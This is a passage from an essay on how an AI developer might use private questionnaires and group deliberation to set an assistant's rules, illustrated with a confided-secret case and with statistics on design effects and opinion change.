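Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the central task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to find the true moral theory. He wants to avoid some people simply imposing their views on others. The sister has little reason to accept a rule that keeps information from her just because most people preferred it. As Habermas would insist, the developer needs a reason that people in her position accept when they hear it.

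Grönlund, Setälä and Herne (2008), in *Deliberation and Civic Virtue*, write that appeals to self-interest do little to persuade others in a discussion, so speakers have to appeal to values that others share. This doesn't prove that people have to meet, since a developer could publish its reasons and invite written objections, though few people would get an answer to theirs.

The main objection to discussion is that it gives fluent and confident speakers more weight, while a questionnaire takes one answer from each person. In a discussion, a good speaker with a weak reason can win more support than someone with a strong reason who is arguing in her third language.

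The deliberative polls that Luskin and colleagues studied are somewhat reassuring, because the small groups did not routinely follow their male, better-educated or richer members. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average movement towards those members' initial opinions was between −0.015 and +0.008, and fewer than half of the groups moved in that direction. But confident speakers could still have swayed the groups, since they are not always rich or educated. The polls also discouraged open votes and did not require a joint decision, whereas a group choosing a rule has to make one.

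*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to code 6,232 statements from 116 online groups at American colleges and universities. Groups tended to move towards the side their members had spoken up for, and the link was stronger where speakers backed their positions with examples and anecdotes. New information made no comparable difference. The researchers take this as a sign that people respond to well-reasoned arguments, but people could also be responding to fluency, because a practised speaker thinks of a good anecdote faster.

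Organisers can reduce the advantage by queueing speakers and limiting the length of each turn, as the platform that hosted these discussions did with a 45-second limit. Preparation may also help. In the trial by Li and colleagues, written reflection before a discussion seemed to improve mainly the contributions of people who already contributed well, while reflection with an AI seemed to improve contributions across the whole range. A language model scored the contributions, and the researchers treat the pattern as only suggestive.

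The two arguments support using group discussion and private answers for different tasks. Groups are good at producing reasons, objections and exceptions, and private answers are better for counting how many people support a rule. If a developer keeps these tasks separate, a fluent speaker can still change people's minds, but those who stay quiet won't be counted as agreeing with her.

### A sequence that keeps both kinds of evidence

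A developer can collect both by questioning the same people privately five times and asking their groups for a verdict once.

| Step | What it reveals | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Private answer | What people say before anyone informs or persuades them | Nobody can tell who changed |
| Balanced information, then a private answer | How far facts change answers | The briefing's effect looks like an effect of discussion |
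| Solitary reflection, then a private answer | What people conclude with time and prompts but no company | Extra time looks like an effect of discussion |
| Discussion in randomly mixed groups, then a private answer | What other people's reasons add | People never face objections they hadn't thought of, or the verdict has to stand for every member's opinion |
| Group verdict with dissents | Which rule people can accept together, and who rejects it | The developer has opinions but no agreed wording, or mistakes silence for consent |
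| Private retest some weeks later | Which changes last | A wish to fit in on the day counts as a value |

A second set of people should get the same briefing and prompts as these groups and answer at the same five moments, but spend the discussion period thinking alone instead of meeting.

The first questionnaire should be short. Li and colleagues used theirs to ask only for people's position on the policy, because they thought more questions might themselves prompt people to reflect.

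People have to answer privately after the discussion but before their group reaches a verdict, or they may repeat what the group has just decided. Retesting them after the verdict then shows whether it changed anyone's mind.

The mix of views in a group can affect its members' opinions even when the briefing is balanced. In *Experimental Methods*, the political scientists Grönlund and Herne describe a Finnish experiment in which 207 people discussed immigration in moderated groups. The organisers assigned people by lot to like-minded groups or to mixed groups with four members from each side. People who began with negative views of immigration became more favourable in both kinds of group, especially the mixed ones. People who began with positive views didn't change in mixed groups but became slightly more favourable in like-minded ones. Everyone had the same briefing and rules, so the mix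 of views made some difference.

Drawing groups at random from everybody can still leave a minority out. If one person in ten would tell the sister, a group of ten has about a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of containing nobody who would. An organiser can sort people into camps by their first private answers, then draw at random within each camp so that every group has at least one member from each.

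Grönlund and Herne also advise organisers to draw lots among those who turn up, which avoids the uneven dropout seen in the health trial by Carman and colleagues. In the immigration experiment, people with negative views were more likely to stay away on the day.

Goyal and colleagues show why studies of deliberation need comparison groups that don't deliberate. In two online deliberative polls that together covered 32 countries, people in the comparison groups never met and only answered the questionnaires. Their opinions still consistently moved closer together, so convergence alone is no sign that discussion had an effect. Among people who deliberated, opinions converged on some issues and spread out on others.

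They also measured whether the ranking of people by their ratings changed. Suppose four people rate the importance of keeping confidences at 1, 3, 7 and 9 out of 10. If they later give 3, 4, 6 and 7, respectively, each has moved towards the middle and their ranking is unchanged. If they instead give 6, 3, 7 and 4, the average and spread are the same as in the first case, but three of the six pairs of people have swapped order. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that kept their order minus the share that reversed it, so it is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

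τ was lower among people who deliberated than in the comparison groups on 97 per cent of the questions in one poll and 93 per cent in the other. Goyal and colleagues suggest that people were reconsidering the issues rather than drifting towards the middle. But conformity could also lower τ, because if each small group converged on its own average, people in different groups would change places in the ranking. The comparison groups also received no briefing, so the difference in τ measures the effect of the whole event rather than of discussion alone.

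Missing replies can also bias a retest. In an earlier Finnish experiment, on nuclear power, 20 of the 135 participants didn't return the follow-up questionnaire three months later. Grönlund and colleagues report that people whose opinions hadn't changed during the event were less likely to reply. An organiser who counts only the replies will therefore overestimate the share of people who changed their minds.

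### Secret ballot or joint statement?

The same experiment compared two ways of reaching a verdict. In November 2006, Setälä, Grönlund and Herne asked residents of the Turku region whether Finland should build a sixth nuclear power plant. The participants read a briefing, questioned two supporters and two opponents of nuclear energy, and spent three hours in 12 small groups. Members of six groups then voted yes, no or blank by secret ballot. The other six groups wrote a common statement, using a set procedure to find viewpoints and facts that all members accepted, but they did not have to agree about the power plant.

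*Citizen Deliberation on Nuclear Power* (2010) reports no systematic difference between the two methods in how opinions changed or in signs of social pressure. Knowledge rose more in the groups that wrote statements, including on four questions that the reading material didn't answer, so the extra learning probably came from the discussion.

The result is some evidence that writing a statement doesn't have to put more pressure on members than a ballot does. It is only weak evidence about groups that must reach a consensus, because the organisers designed their procedure to avoid extreme pressure. Every group also had to reach some kind of verdict, so the experiment can't show whether having to decide at all affects people's opinions.

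A ballot protects people who disagree and shows how many of them there are, but it doesn't record their reasons, and it limits voters to the options listed. Denise's jury arrived at the exception for immediate danger in its verdict by redrafting a text, and a vote between telling and not telling would have left it out. A jury's statement can also inform outsiders. *Citizens’ Jury Statement Increased Readers’ Knowledge of the Issue*, from the University of Turku, reports a field experiment in which people knew more about an issue after reading what a citizens' jury had written.

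Groups can do both by writing a statement together and then voting on it in secret. Anyone who votes against it should be able to explain why in their own words. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites research in which language models' summaries systematically underrepresented minority views and changed with the order of the contributions, so using a model to summarise the dissents could distort them.

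### What discussion costs in sample size

Discussion makes each answer less informative. Ten people who spend an afternoon together hear the same arguments and anecdotes, so they tend to give similar answers, and the tenth answer adds less information than the first. The intra-group correlation, *r*, measures this similarity on a scale from 0, if group members' answers are no more alike than strangers' answers, to 1, if all members of a group give the same answer.

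A statistical guide, PlasmoGenEpi's *The Design Effect*, gives the correction. For groups of *n* people, researchers divide the number of participants by

1 + (n − 1)r

With 300 people in 30 groups of ten and an *r* of 0.1, this is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The 300 answers therefore carry as much information as about 158 independent ones (300/1.9). If half of the participants favour a rule, the margin of error grows from about 5.7 percentage points to 7.8. To match the precision of 300 independent answers, the developer would need 570 people in 57 groups.

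Smaller groups raise the effective sample size. The same 300 people in 60 groups of five are equivalent to about 214 independent people, though each group hears fewer points of view. A higher correlation lowers the effective sample size. With an *r* of 0.3, the 30 groups of ten are equivalent to only about 81 independent people. If everyone in each group gave the same answer, they would be equivalent to 30, one for each group. The *r* of 0.1 is an assumption, so the developer should estimate *r* from the answers people give after discussion, separately for each question.

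Another reason to collect people's answers before they meet is that those answers keep their full value. Answers from people who never meet also keep their full value, however often those people answer.

The same correction limits what the nuclear power experiment can show. With an *r* of 0.1, its 135 participants gave about as much information as 67 independent people, or about 33 for each method. A simple comparison of two groups that size reliably detects only differences of at least about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in social pressure.

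### When private answers and verdicts conflict

Suppose a developer follows the sequence for the confided secret. It recruits 600 people, randomly assigns half of them to 30 groups of ten, and has the other half do everything alone. Each time, it asks whether the assistant should tell the sister about the drinking if she asks and the brother is in no immediate danger. These invented figures show the percentage who say yes.

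| Private answer | People who meet | People who never meet |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 58% | 58% |
| After information | 49% | 49% |
| After reflection | 47% | 48% |
| After discussion, or more time alone | 34% | 46% |
| Six weeks later | 40% | 45% |

Twenty-six of the 30 groups decide that the assistant should keep the secret unless the brother's life is in immediate danger, and four decide that it should tell. The 26 groups have 260 members, of whom 74 had just said in private that they would tell. Only 30 of those 74 record a dissent, and the other 44 go along with a rule they wouldn't have chosen, as Denise did.

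Right after the discussion, the two sets of people are 12 points apart. With an *r* of 0.1, chance could easily produce a gap of up to about nine points, so discussion probably had an effect. Six weeks later the gap is five points, which could be chance. Even with 600 participants, the developer can't claim that discussion changed people's answers permanently.

It still has to choose a rule for handling such conflicts, and it should do so before it sees the results. Otherwise it can pick whichever record suits it.

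If people changed their answers because they learned a fact, their later answers should replace the earlier ones, since averaging the two would give weight to a mistake. In this example, the developer would check whether those who switched after the briefing cite something from it, such as the assistant's inability to verify who is asking.

If a verdict still has majority support in private at the retest, the developer can adopt it as the shared rule. Here, six weeks later, 60 per cent of the people who met would keep the secret, as would 55 per cent of those who never met. The developer should describe the verdict as a rule most people accept rather than a value they all hold, because of the 44 who went along.

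If most participants, asked privately, had gone back to favoring telling the sister, the verdict would have rested on agreement that didn't last. The developer should then ask new groups the same question and show them the dissenters' reasons. Until those groups decide, it needs a provisional rule, preferably the one whose effects are easier to undo. That rule is to keep the secret, because the assistant can still tell the sister later but can't take back what it has told her. This argument fails when the brother could die during the wait, which is a reason to keep the exception for immediate danger even in a provisional rule.

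The developer should do more than count dissents when the dissenters are the people who would suffer the consequences. Suppose most of the 30 recorded dissents come from people who have lost a relative to alcohol. They may be generalising from one painful case, as Denise did from her father's, or they may know something about secrecy that the others don't. The developer should read their reasons before deciding which is true, and ask more people with that experience.

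Some questions will stay open after all this. Mushkani uses the record of a discussion to sort criteria into three groups: those a model can be scored on, those that are contested, and those that the material people saw can't settle. A developer could sort its rules the same way. It might score its assistant on keeping a secret from someone who asks casually, but mark as contested the question of how serious a danger has to be to justify revealing it.

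### Training on private answers, on verdicts or on both

A developer who trains only on private answers has to choose which ones. The initial answers favour telling the sister by 58 to 42, while the retest favours keeping the secret by 60 to 40 among those who met. If the assistant learns to do whatever scores higher, it will always tell if trained on the initial answers and never tell if trained on the retest. Either way, its behaviour won't reflect the views of the large minority. Answers to this question also don't specify what counts as immediate danger.

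The verdicts supply an exception and a wording, but there are only 30 of them. They also make people look more certain than they are, because 87 per cent of the groups favour keeping the secret, but only 60 per cent of their members still do six weeks later. If the brother says that he sometimes drives after two or three drinks, an assistant trained on the verdicts might apply the rule with more confidence than the members had.

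*Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that a single moderate answer can hide several clusters of judgments that rest on incompatible values. To preserve that disagreement, the developer can train on both records and store, for each case, the verdict and its wording, the private answers at every stage, and the dissents with their reasons. The assistant then follows the verdict in the central case. If the sister asks, it tells her that it doesn't pass on what other people say to it. It gives this reply whether or not her brother has confided anything, because a reply used only when he had would reveal that he had. In the driving case, where the record shows that people are divided, it might press the brother to tell someone or refer the case to a trained person.

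A developer who keeps the disagreement still has to decide whether the assistant should tell the sister. Somebody also has to decide how much disagreement makes a case uncertain, and users may find the assistant harder to predict.

The stored reasons also help when a user argues back. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that people should be able to tell whether an AI has changed its position for a reason or only to please them. If the sister becomes upset, the assistant should be kind to her and keep the secret. If she says that her brother has just texted her from his car to say goodbye, that new fact falls under the exception, and the assistant should tell her what it knows and help her reach him.
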